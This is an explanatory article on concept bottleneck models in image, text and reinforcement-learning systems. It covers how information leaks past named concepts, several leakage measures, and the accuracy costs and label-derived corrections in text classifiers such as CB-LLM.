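# Concept bottlenecks in language models and reinforcement learning policies: leakage, cost and control

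## What is a concept bottleneck, and how does information leak past it?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network in which each variable represents a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "bone spur present" or "black wings". The network first estimates the concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those estimates. A person can read the estimates to see what the answer is based on, and can change one to see how it affects the answer.

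The design was developed for image classification. Versions from 2009 recognised faces and animals, but networks that learned to predict labels directly from pixels soon outperformed them, and for some years the approach was used mainly where training examples were scarce. Researchers have since built the same layer into programs that classify or write text, and into agents that learn by trial and error. Work in those fields uses some additional terms. A token is the unit of text, a word or a piece of one, that a language model reads and writes. A logit is the raw score a network gives an option before it converts scores into probabilities. A policy is the function an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which is one run of its task from start to finish.

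In all of these systems, the answer can depend on information that no concept on the list names. Researchers call this leakage, and it showed up early in the work on images. The more information leaks, the less anyone can trust the list.

### Input, concepts, answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the version that most later work starts from. A function $g$ maps the input $x$ to $k$ concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a function $f$ maps those values to the prediction, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. In the paper's main example, $x$ is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $y$ is the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. Each training x-ray must come with radiologists' grades for both the findings and the disease, but a new x-ray needs neither.

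Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts lie from the true ones, and the task loss $L_Y$ measures how far the prediction lies from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. In independent training, $g$ learns the concepts from the input while $f$ separately learns the label from the *true* concepts, so that $f$ meets predicted concepts only once training is over. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from whatever $g$ outputs. Joint training fits both at once:

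$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. At $\lambda = 0$ the model is an ordinary network with a layer of $k$ units, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, training approaches the sequential regime. The choice of regime affects leakage. Under joint training, task errors change the concept values. Sequential training prevents this, but $f$ can still learn to use any stray information that $g$ left in its outputs. Under independent training, $f$ is trained only on true concepts, so it cannot learn to use that information.

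The bottleneck models graded x-rays at least as accurately as a standard network. Joint and sequential models had a typical grading error of 0.418, independent models 0.435, and the standard network 0.441. The bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes. The standard network misclassified 17.5% of images, the joint model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%.

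In return, the bottleneck lets a person intervene by setting a concept to a chosen value and having $f$ recompute the answer. A simplified $f$ might add one grade of severity for a bone spur and one for a narrowed joint. If the model predicts "spur: yes" and "narrowed: yes" from an x-ray, it outputs grade 2. If a radiologist then decides that the spur is an artefact of the scan and changes that entry to "no", the model outputs grade 1. Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions on the real x-ray model by replacing predicted values with true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

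In the same experiments, setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the x-rays made the task loss dominate. Replacing that model's concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse, which means the model was using those values for something other than the concepts they were named after.

### A concept that is always true

For example, suppose a model sorts photographs of ducks and gulls, in equal numbers, and its only concept is "has feathers", which is true of every bird in the set. The model outputs 0.9 for this concept on every duck and 0.8 on every gull.

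The true concept carries 0 bits of information about which bird is in the picture. The model's value for it carries 1 bit, the most possible with two equally common classes. If $f$ puts its cut at 0.85, it classifies every photograph correctly. The concept predictions also count as correct, since 0.9 and 0.8 both round to "yes". The model then has perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy, even though its stated reason has nothing to do with its answer.

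If a person confirms that a gull has feathers by setting the value to 1, the value is above the cut and the model outputs "duck". Confirming feathers on every photograph lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every edit is correct.

Joint training would find this solution because it lowers the task loss much more than it raises the concept loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, outputting 0.8 instead of 0.9 on half the photographs adds about 0.06 to the average concept loss, while the extra class information removes up to 0.69 from the task loss. The network could also use 0.99 and 0.98, which would add even less to the concept loss, so a larger $\lambda$ discourages leakage without ruling it out. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, saw roughly this pattern in trained models. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled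 off above zero, and beyond a value of about 10 the models began to learn the task badly or to leak more again.

The problem also affects sequentially trained models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested jointly and sequentially trained models against the goals Koh and colleagues had set for the design and found that neither kind met them. The concepts did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

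Ordinary test scores do not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of coloured shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the task labels perfectly. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's task accuracy did not change, but the other model, which was trained with a tenth of the concept supervision, lost 67 points.

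### Inside the values and around them

In the duck-and-gull case, the concept value itself carries the extra information. This can happen whenever concepts are soft, meaning that the model passes them on as graded numbers. Hard concepts, which the model passes on as yes-or-no or category values, can carry far less extra information. Concepts can again carry more in concept embedding models, a popular variant that gives each concept a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes a blend of the two to $f$. Parisini and colleagues point out that the concept loss acts only on the blending weight, so the vectors themselves can hold a great deal of information about the label.

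Information can also go around the concepts altogether. Some models compute $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is an unnamed summary of the input that runs beside the list. This is a side channel, and most text generators have one. It undermines interventions in its own way. As Koh and colleagues noted, nobody can cleanly edit one concept while a second path may be tracking the same property without a label. Set "bone spur" to "no", and the side channel may go on supplying the spur. (An agent that makes many decisions in a row may offer further openings, over time.)

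Both routes tend to arise because the list of concepts is too short. A set of concepts is complete when $I(y; x \mid c) = 0$, meaning that once the concepts $c$ are known, the input $x$ adds no information about the label $y$. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the input holds any hint of spread, joint training will lower the task loss by encoding that hint in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who then corrects the grade unknowingly overwrites the hint. A designer who notices that the model is underperforming may instead add a side channel for the missing information, which then also reaches the output without being labelled as a concept.

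When the same researchers deleted a sizeable share of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. They also traced leakage to weak concept supervision, concept values that are more expressive than the labels they stand for, and an $f$ that is too simple for the task. In the last case, the network distorts its concept values to make up for what $f$ cannot compute.

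Extra information does not reliably make up for missing concepts, however. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a known omission. Models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two types, and the concept list left out four of the ten foot shapes that would appear in testing. A standard network reached 88% accuracy. None of four bottleneck designs beat it, even after the experimenters corrected every listed concept, although three of the four could pass information beyond the list. In the embedding model, a simple classifier fitted to the vectors of robots with the unlisted feet could recover the foot shape 99% of the time. But the vectors held it in a different form from the one the model was trained on, so $f$ made little use of it.

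### Four ways to put a number on it

Three measures of leakage use the same two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$, in bits, and the mutual information $I(a; b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$.

The concept-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues compares what a predicted concept reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals:

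$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The model's score is the average over its concepts. Their inter-concept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. A predicted "wing colour" that gives away more about "beak shape" than the true wing colour does is leaking, even if neither says much about the species:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad r(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

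Dividing by the entropies in $r$ keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Across eight dataset settings, CTL correlated with the accuracy that models lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. ICL usually predicted this loss less well. Both scores stayed close to zero, as they should, for models with hard concepts and independent training.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, start from a different observation, that concepts irrelevant to a task should be useless for it. They sort the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one on predicted values and one on true values, and take the gap between their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms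 against misses). Repeating this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$ gives

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0)$$

where $Z$, which is 1 minus the average F1 score on the true concepts, scales the maximum to 1.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, go for the definition directly. They estimate what the predicted concepts add about the label for someone who already has the true ones:

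$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

The average log-loss of a trained classifier stands in for each entropy on the right. One classifier takes only $c$ as input, and the other takes both $\hat{c}$ and $c$. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how good the classifiers are. Makonnen and colleagues tested it mainly on synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, where gradient-boosted decision trees tracked the true value most consistently. Some configurations gave negative estimates, which are a sign of noise because information cannot be negative.

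| Measure | True labels it needs | Result for the ducks and gulls |
|---|---|---|
| CTL (Parisini and colleagues) | concepts and task | 1, the maximum |
| ICL (Parisini and colleagues) | concepts only | none, since it needs two concepts |
| LEAK (Debole and colleagues) | concepts and task | 1, the maximum |
| $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ (Makonnen and colleagues) | concepts and task | 1 bit |

The formulas do not always agree. CTL subtracts one quantity of information from another, so a concept detector scores zero if it loses some of the concept's real information and leaks an equal amount of other information. The conditional measure would detect that leak, as well as leaked information that appears only when several concepts are considered together. But it requires fitting a classifier to all the concepts at once, which takes more data.

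All of these measures need the true values of the concepts, which is awkward for text. When nobody has annotated the data, a language model now usually proposes the concepts and also fills in their values, so there are no true values to compare against until people label a sample.

### A near-zero score from a model that ignores its concepts

The measures share a more serious blind spot, which Skirzyński and colleagues encountered when they computed CTL and ICL for their four designs on the robot pictures. The plain bottleneck model scored 0.0523 on CTL and 0.0124 on ICL. The embedding model and a probabilistic variant scored higher on both. The fourth design, an energy-based model that scores how well images, concepts and labels fit together, scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, apparently almost free of leakage.

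Until somebody intervenes, that design predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concept values stayed clean because the model wasn't using them. After an intervention, the model switches to predicting from its concepts. With concept labels produced by an image-and-text model, its accuracy dropped from 84% to 66% when the experimenters corrected at most one concept per robot. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but the explanation does not depend on the exact figures. CTL, ICL and the other two measures cover only the information in $\hat{c}$, so a model that bypasses $\hat{c}$ entirely passes all of them.

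Another test in the same benchmark avoids part of the problem by replacing each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding leaves every concept's stated value unchanged, so it should not affect the final answers of a model that uses only those values. When the concepts were the ones that determined a robot's type, rounding did not change the plain model's accuracy, and true corrections raised it by 25 points on the robots that received them. When an image-and-text model had labelled the concepts, true corrections lowered the plain model's accuracy by 15 points. Rounding alone lowered it by 11, so the model had been using information in the unrounded numbers.

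Feeding a model its own rounded answers requires no concept labels, so this test can be used where the four measures cannot. But accuracy can drop without leakage, because rounding 0.55 up to "yes" also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concept. In the embedding model, the test lowered accuracy even on the good concepts, where true corrections helped. A drop with both the model's own answers and the true ones is therefore much stronger evidence of leakage than a drop with the model's own answers alone.

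### Hard concepts, and a penalty for saying too much

Rounding the concept values would stop the leak in the duck and gull example. If the model may pass on only "yes" or "no", then 0.9 and 0.8 both become "yes" and the extra information is gone. But the model can then no longer tell the birds apart, because "has feathers" is the only concept on its list. With a complete list, using such hard concepts may not reduce accuracy at all. With an incomplete one, the model can do no better than a classifier that knows only the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues measured this upper limit on their five datasets. It was 99.9% or more with the full list and between 65.5% and 84.0% with the shortened lists.

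Rounding also discards the detector's uncertainty and the connections between concepts, and later designs try to recover some of this information. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes two of them. One makes each concept's value depend on the concepts before it, while the other uses a single joint distribution to capture how concepts vary together. Correcting "black wings" can then also change the estimate of "dark tail".

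Researchers differ on whether hard concepts remove leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, but their definition also requires independent training. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which hard concepts still leaked, though less. Both claims can be true, because hard concepts can leak without independent training. A yes-or-no value can hold up to one bit, and that bit isn't guaranteed to be correct. If a detector tends to miss bone spurs in knees that otherwise look healthy, its mistakes contain information about the disease, and an $f$ that learns from the detector's outputs can use that information. Independent training prevents this because $f$ never sees the mistakes while it is learning.

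Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the concept values soft and change the loss. Their diagnosis turns on two words from statistics. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it holds everything about that concept, and minimal if it holds nothing else. The usual concept loss rewards only sufficiency. A variable $z_j$ could encode the whole input and still satisfy it perfectly, provided that the concept can be read off. They therefore add a third term, with a weight $\gamma$, which penalises

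$$D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

This is the distance between the value the network computes from the input and the value expected from the concept label alone. Under the assumed distributions, it reduces to a squared error. The network's value should be near $+3$ for every input where the concept is present and near $-3$ for every input where it is absent. In the small example, the ducks and the gulls would have the same target, and the model would be penalized for any gap between their values.

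This also gives interventions a definite meaning. In the usual design, a present concept corresponds to a probability of 1 and so to an infinite logit, which an intervention can't use. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". With the penalty, the value for "present" is $+3$.

Even a perfect penalty would leave the accuracy ceiling in place, because $z_j$ would then depend on the input only through the concept, and the answer could be no better than one computed from the true concepts. With an incomplete concept list, the model would lose the same accuracy that it loses with hard concepts. In practice, $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two losses. The method also requires a concept label for every training example, and labelling is already the expensive part of these models.

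### Is leakage always a fault?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that a concept layer isn't really a bottleneck if no term in the training objective limits what a concept variable may hold. This is hard to dispute mathematically, and the ducks and gulls are an example of it. They add that such a model lacks both advertised benefits, because a variable's value no longer has the meaning of its label and changing that value changes other things too.

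*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that leakage occurs but argues that it is not always bad. Concept sets are rarely complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, so in practice $I(y; x \mid c)$ is almost never zero. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that banning leakage therefore guarantees a model that is less accurate than it could be, and that people will not use it. He adds that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable seldom say how they would measure this. He proposes measuring concept accuracy, task accuracy, and whether predictions improve as a person corrects more concepts. He calls leakage benign if it leaves all three intact, and argues that designers can encourage benign leakage by training a model to do well on its task when all its concepts have been set by hand.

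*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that leakage of task information into a model with too few concepts can be useful if it is well controlled, but holds that leakage from one concept into another is always undesirable.

The robot benchmark gives the defence some support. On the list missing the foot shapes, the embedding model reached 85.8% before any correction, against 77.6% for the plain model. After every concept was corrected, it still led by 87.6% to 85.7%. The extra information improved the results, and corrections still helped. Skirzyński and colleagues also found malign leakage, on real photographs of 25 bird species. A model whose concepts came from an image-and-text model fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when they replaced every concept with its true value, though this again was one training run.

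Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's arguments seems weaker. Critics say that a reader can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts. He replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But a model with hard concepts and no side channel computes its answer only from the list, so the list fully explains what the model did. Such a model makes more mistakes because an incomplete list lacks some of the information needed to determine the correct label, but a reader can trace those mistakes.

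Parisini and colleagues give a reason to doubt that responding well to corrections shows that a model uses its concepts properly. Embedding models are trained with corrections, and in two of five datasets the researchers found that the vector matching a concept's true state had come to hold more information about the label than the other vector. They call this alignment leakage. Correcting a concept in such a model may therefore give it more information about the label, which raises accuracy even if the model doesn't use the concept properly. In their view, a model that responds badly to corrections has certainly leaked, but one that responds well may have leaked too. Leakage can pass its defender's tests for being benign even if the list of concepts doesn't explain the model's answer. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a classifier that takes corrections, but such a list is a poor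 guide to what the model is doing.

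## What does a concept bottleneck cost a text classifier?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" to a restaurant review or "sport" to a news item. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it further on labelled texts. To add a concept bottleneck, they insert a layer of concepts such as "overpriced" or "friendly service" and compute the label from those. In published results, the loss of accuracy ranges from zero to about 20 percentage points, depending on the task and the source of the concept labels. Results that show no loss need the closest scrutiny, because leakage can hide one.

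Concept labels are hard to get for text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that useful concepts often depend on the task and the context, and are hard to list in advance. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an annotator may also have to read a whole text to label a single concept. Most developers have therefore used language models to list the concepts, label the texts or do both.

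### Asking a language model about every text

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 both to generate the concepts and to measure them in each text. In its Text Bottleneck Models, each concept has a question, a set of allowed answers and a score for each answer. For "build quality" in a product review, "positive" scores +1, "negative" scores −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" score 0. A linear layer multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up. These are hard concepts, and GPT-4 is not trained on the task, so task errors cannot change their values.

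The list of concepts starts empty. The program looks for training texts that the model labels badly and that have similar scores on the current concepts. If the list holds only "atmosphere" and "food quality", a three-star review that praises both but criticizes the short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. Given such cases, GPT-4 might propose "menu variety". The program keeps a new concept if it improves predictions on a sample of 100 training texts, and it stops after 30 rounds.

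On three sentiment classification datasets, these models averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks they averaged 74.5% against 82.3%, with gaps of 14 points on patents and 19.5 on fake news. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits easily into independent parts. In fake news, whether a claim is true may depend on when somebody made it, and a sum of separate scores cannot express that dependence.

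The comparison with GPT-3.5 reflects both the effect of the bottleneck and the difference between two language models. GPT-4 without a bottleneck averaged 84.0% on the sentiment datasets and 76.5% on the other tasks, but its prompt held at most ten labelled examples, while the bottleneck model usually learned from 250. Most test sets had only 250 texts, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

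Three of the researchers also reviewed the concepts and judged 25% redundant and 15% "leaky", meaning that the concept directly performs the task. Such a concept may measure exactly what its name says, but that is nearly the same as what the classifier has to predict. On Yelp reviews, where the model predicts the star rating, adding "customer recommendation" greatly reduced error, and whether a customer recommends a place is closely related to the rating they give it. The median correlation between GPT-4's answers and crowd workers' judgements was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news, where one concept concerned fact-checking and GPT-4 could not look anything up.

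This search only ever adds concepts, so an early bad choice stays on the list. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, let the program change its mind. It keeps a short list, often of about five concepts, and repeatedly drops one. A language model looks at part of the data, $S$ (half of it, for instance), and proposes a replacement. The rest of the data, $S^c$, decides whether the replacement gets in, with probability

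$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S, \text{new list}, X)}{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S, \text{old list}, X)}\right\}$$

where $X$ stands for the texts and $y$ for their labels. A concept that makes the held-out labels more probable always gets in. One that makes them only 0.6 times as probable gets in 60% of the time, which keeps the search from settling too early.

The method splits the data because both simpler options fail. If the language model sees no data, it proposes many irrelevant concepts and the search is slow. If it sees all the data and its proposals are treated as draws from the final distribution, the acceptance ratio is always 1, so every proposal is accepted and the data can no longer be used to correct for poor proposals. With the split, Feng and colleagues prove that the search converges on the best-predicting concept lists as the number of texts grows, even if the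 language model's prior is poor. They report better accuracy than other interpretable methods on text, images and tables, and in some settings better accuracy than ordinary networks. However, each prediction averages over many lists, so a reader has to examine more than one to understand it. The acceptance rule also doesn't penalise concepts that restate the label.

### Keeping some human labels

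Tan and colleagues wanted to keep human judgement in the process without paying for all of it. In their method, C³M, people label a small set of texts for a few concepts. ChatGPT then suggests more concepts, such as "soundtrack" for film reviews, and labels the remaining texts as positive, negative or unknown on each. Since many of these labels are wrong, C³M trains on blends of two texts. If $z$ is the network's internal representation of a text, the blend is

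$$\hat{z} = \hat{\lambda} z^{(i)} + (1-\hat{\lambda}) z^{(j)}$$

with the same mixture for the concepts and the task label. The program draws $\hat{\lambda}$ at random but never below one half. Blending makes it harder for the network to fit any one wrong label closely.

With human labels alone, the bottleneck lowered scores on restaurant reviews only slightly. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that many of these studies use, scored 71.4% without a bottleneck and 71.0% with one. GPT-2 lost 2.7 points. After the researchers added the texts that ChatGPT had labelled, ordinary RoBERTa rose to 73.1%, but the bottleneck version fell to 69.9%. Blending raised the bottleneck version to 72.9%. A much smaller and older kind of network improved from 40.6% to 56.5% with the bottleneck on the human-labelled data. It evidently learned things from the concept labels that it did not learn from the task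 labels alone.

Joint training worked best here, whereas all three training regimes did about equally well in the x-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues. Tan and colleagues explain that joint training aligns the concept values better with the task labels. That may be a real improvement, but it could also be leakage. Concept accuracy was also higher under joint training, and replacing wrong concepts with correct ones raised task accuracy substantially, which suggests that leakage isn't the whole explanation.

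### Scoring by similarity

Asking a language model about every concept in every text gets expensive. For 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put the number of calls at more than 266 million. Their own classifier, CB-LLM, avoids nearly all of them. (They also built a text generator, which belongs to the next section.) The classifier takes five steps to build:

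1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class separately. "Overpriced", for instance, comes from the list for negative reviews. The four datasets ended up with between 208 and 476 concepts each.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector that reflects its meaning, processes every concept name and every training text. The dot product of the two vectors, $S_c(x)_i = \mathcal{E}(c_i) \cdot \mathcal{E}(x)$, is the score of text $x$ on concept $i$.
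3. "Automatic concept correction" adjusts these scores using the true class of each text.
4. The language model and a new concept layer train together to reproduce the adjusted scores from the text alone.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept values, after a function has set the negative ones to zero. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

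Scoring the largest dataset took less than two hours, while labelling 1,000 of its texts with a language model took almost nine. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) go further by predicting from text-concept similarity alone, for tasks with few labelled examples.

Sun and colleagues tested CB-LLM on business reviews (Yelp), news items in four topics (AGNews), encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia) and single sentences from film reviews (SST2). As a baseline, they rebuilt the two earlier methods as one model and used Llama 3 8B to label 1,000 texts per dataset.

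| Test accuracy, RoBERTa | SST2 | Yelp | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no bottleneck | 94.62% | 97.78% | 95.08% | 99.17% |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.07% | 98.06% | 94.53% | 99.28% |
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.12% | 93.12% | 90.09% | 98.31% |
| Rebuilt earlier methods | 92.70% | 95.34% | 89.72% | 98.43% |

The corrected model stays within 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning and beats it on two datasets, which is the basis for claiming that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. That result depends almost entirely on the correction in step 3, since without it the model trails fine-tuning by 4.5 to 5 points on three datasets and by 0.9 on DBpedia. The uncorrected model also trails the rebuilt baseline on three of the four datasets, although the paper's text says it significantly outperforms that baseline. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, the uncorrected model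 does beat the baseline on all four.

### A correction that contains the answer

The correction rule is short. Let $\mathcal{M}(c_i)$ be the class for which ChatGPT proposed concept $i$, and let $y$ be the true class of the text. Then

$$\tilde{S}_i(x) = \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M}(c_i) = y] \cdot \max\big(0,\; S_c(x)_i\big)$$

The first factor is 1 if the concept belongs to the text's true class and 0 otherwise, so only positive scores for that class remain.

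Suppose two customers write the same review, "Superb noodles, far too expensive", but one rates the restaurant well and the other rates it badly. If the raw scores are 0.5 for "overpriced" and 0.6 for "amazing flavors", the rule changes them to 0 and 0.6 for the happy customer and to 0.5 and 0 for the unhappy one. Because the text is the same, the label alone determines which concept the training data records as present.

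As long as at least one corrected score is nonzero, the positions of the zeros determine the class, so $H(y \mid \tilde{S}) = 0$. True concepts would usually leave some uncertainty about the label, because many reviews contain both praise and complaints. To reproduce the corrected scores, the network has to work out the class of a text and then reflect it in the scores of the concepts belonging to that class. Its value for "overpriced" comes to mean something like "a negative review that mentions the price", and the linear layer can recover the class by adding up each class's concepts.

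The test accuracy is still genuine, since the model sees no labels at test time, but the correction makes it unclear where that accuracy comes from. RoBERTa can classify these texts at 94% or better without any concepts, and the corrected targets may teach the concept layer to pass that ability along. If so, the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy because it blocks very little information.

The label enters CB-LLM's concepts through their training targets, so training the concepts before the final layer does not keep it out. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a stricter separation for images, in which one model writes a caption and a second model classifies the caption without seeing the image. The classifier's errors are never used to train the captioning model.

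The correction can fix real mistakes in the similarity scores. A review that praises low prices may well score high on "overpriced" because both are about prices, and setting that score to zero removes the error. Sun and colleagues credit such fixes for the gain in accuracy. But the correction also removes correct scores, as with the happy noodle customer, and adds information about the class to the targets. Comparing accuracy with and without the correction cannot separate these effects.

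The human ratings don't separate them either. Crowd workers saw a concept's name beside the texts on which its value was highest and rated the match from 1 to 5. The corrected model averaged 4.12 and the rebuilt baseline 2.75, though the two tied at 3.47 on SST2. Workers also tended to prefer the corrected model's explanations of individual predictions. So the names keep some of their meaning, but a value that stood for "a negative review that mentions the price" would also be highest on complaints about prices and would get a good rating. The workers rated only the corrected version of CB-LLM, so the effect of the correction on meaning is unknown. Some of the published examples suggest that the values follow the topic more closely than the name. One of the texts that scored highest on "clever and unexpected humor" is a sentence mocking a film in which elbows in the face are meant to be funny.

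### How to find out

The most direct control would be to replace "overpriced" and the other concepts with random words, assign each word to the class of the concept it replaces, and run all five steps again. If accuracy stayed near 94% on SST2, it would not depend on the concepts' meaning. Accuracy probably would stay there with the correction switched on, because the zeros reveal the class whatever the names are. The paper's accuracy tables include no such run.

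The uncorrected model could usefully be run with random concept names too, since several hundred similarities to arbitrary phrases might describe a text quite well. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) notes that embeddings from pretrained image-and-text models hold far more than a concept's meaning, and that a linear layer can exploit the excess. It limits how many concepts each prediction can use, which leaves less room for this. For CB-LLM, an experimenter could cut the list to one concept per class. If the model still classified 98% of Yelp reviews correctly using only "overpriced" and "amazing flavors", it would be using those two values as class labels, because a person who knew only how strongly each review suggests the two concepts could not do as well.

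Hard concepts would help only if the labelling were done differently. Rounding the corrected scores to yes or no leaves the zeros in place, and with them the class. The yes-or-no labels have to come from a person or a model that reads the text without knowing its class, and the final layer has to train on those labels. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a measure that fits this set-up:

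$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_f - \mathrm{ACC}_{\mathrm{Optimal}},\, 0)$$

Here $\mathrm{ACC}_f$ is the model's accuracy and $\mathrm{ACC}_{\mathrm{Optimal}}$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the true concepts. If the model's accuracy is higher, the difference must come from something other than the concepts. The rebuilt baseline cannot serve as the optimal classifier, because it had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. Careful human labelling would be slow for a few hundred concepts per dataset, but practical for ten or twenty. The same labels would also make it possible to compute the leakage scores that Skirzyński and colleagues computed for pictures of robots.

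### Deleting "overpriced"

People can edit a concept bottleneck model, which is part of the reason to accept its drawbacks. In what Sun and colleagues call concept unlearning, a user switches off one concept or removes its weights from the final layer. They chose "overpriced" because people and places differ in what counts as expensive. Removing it changed the predictions for 2,726 Yelp test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model, used to check whether one statement follows from another, detected "overpriced" in 2,162 of those reviews, or 79%. Removing "unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and the same check detected that concept in 85% of those reviews.

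The deletion clearly acts on reviews about prices. Its precision is hard to assess without knowing how often the same judge finds "overpriced" in negative reviews generally. The 79% would be strong evidence of precision if that rate were 10%, but weak evidence if it were 70%. It would also help to know how many price complaints kept their original prediction. Since the model was right on about 98% of Yelp reviews, most of the 2,726 customers had probably given a bad rating, so the edit mostly turned correct predictions into wrong ones by the dataset's labels. A user who wants the model to ignore prices may accept that.

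The correction step set the training target for "overpriced" to zero for every positive review, so deleting the concept also removes some general evidence that a review is negative. That could account for some of the 564 changed reviews in which the judge did not find the concept, though the judge also makes mistakes. The other negative concepts were trained on the same kind of class-based targets and may still respond to a complaint about the bill. This could be tested with pairs of reviews that differ only in such a complaint. If the model no longer uses price, both reviews in a pair should get the same prediction.

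### Results from another group

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared CB-LLM and C³M with their own method on five datasets. With BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, CB-LLM reached 91.4% on film genres, against 91.7% for the ordinary model. Its F1 score for detecting the concepts was only 29.8 out of 100, and ranged from 29.2 to 56.0 on the other datasets.

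Leakage would produce a model that gets the answer right and the concepts wrong, but these figures do not measure leakage directly. The reference labels came from a language model, Gemma 2 9B. The two rival methods had trained on labels of that kind and CB-LLM had not, and the researchers had to convert CB-LLM's graded values to yes or no before scoring them. Some of its shortfall may therefore be disagreement between two ways of labelling.

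Their own method, CT-CBM, is designed to find a short, nearly complete list of concepts. It trains one version of the model with a side channel and one without it, adds concepts until the version without it reaches 95% of the other's performance, and then discards the side channel. On AGNews it needed 12 concepts and scored 90.6%, against 91.0% for ordinary BERT, with a concept F1 of 74.5. Correcting concepts by hand raised accuracy to 91.8%.

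Even here, the concept names can be misleading. When Bhan and colleagues changed the word "stock" to "man" in a business story, the concept "acronyms/initials" became active and the model reclassified the story as sport. They call this a misunderstanding of the concept. They trained CT-CBM jointly in these experiments, so the concept's value may also have picked up information about sport that is unrelated to initials.

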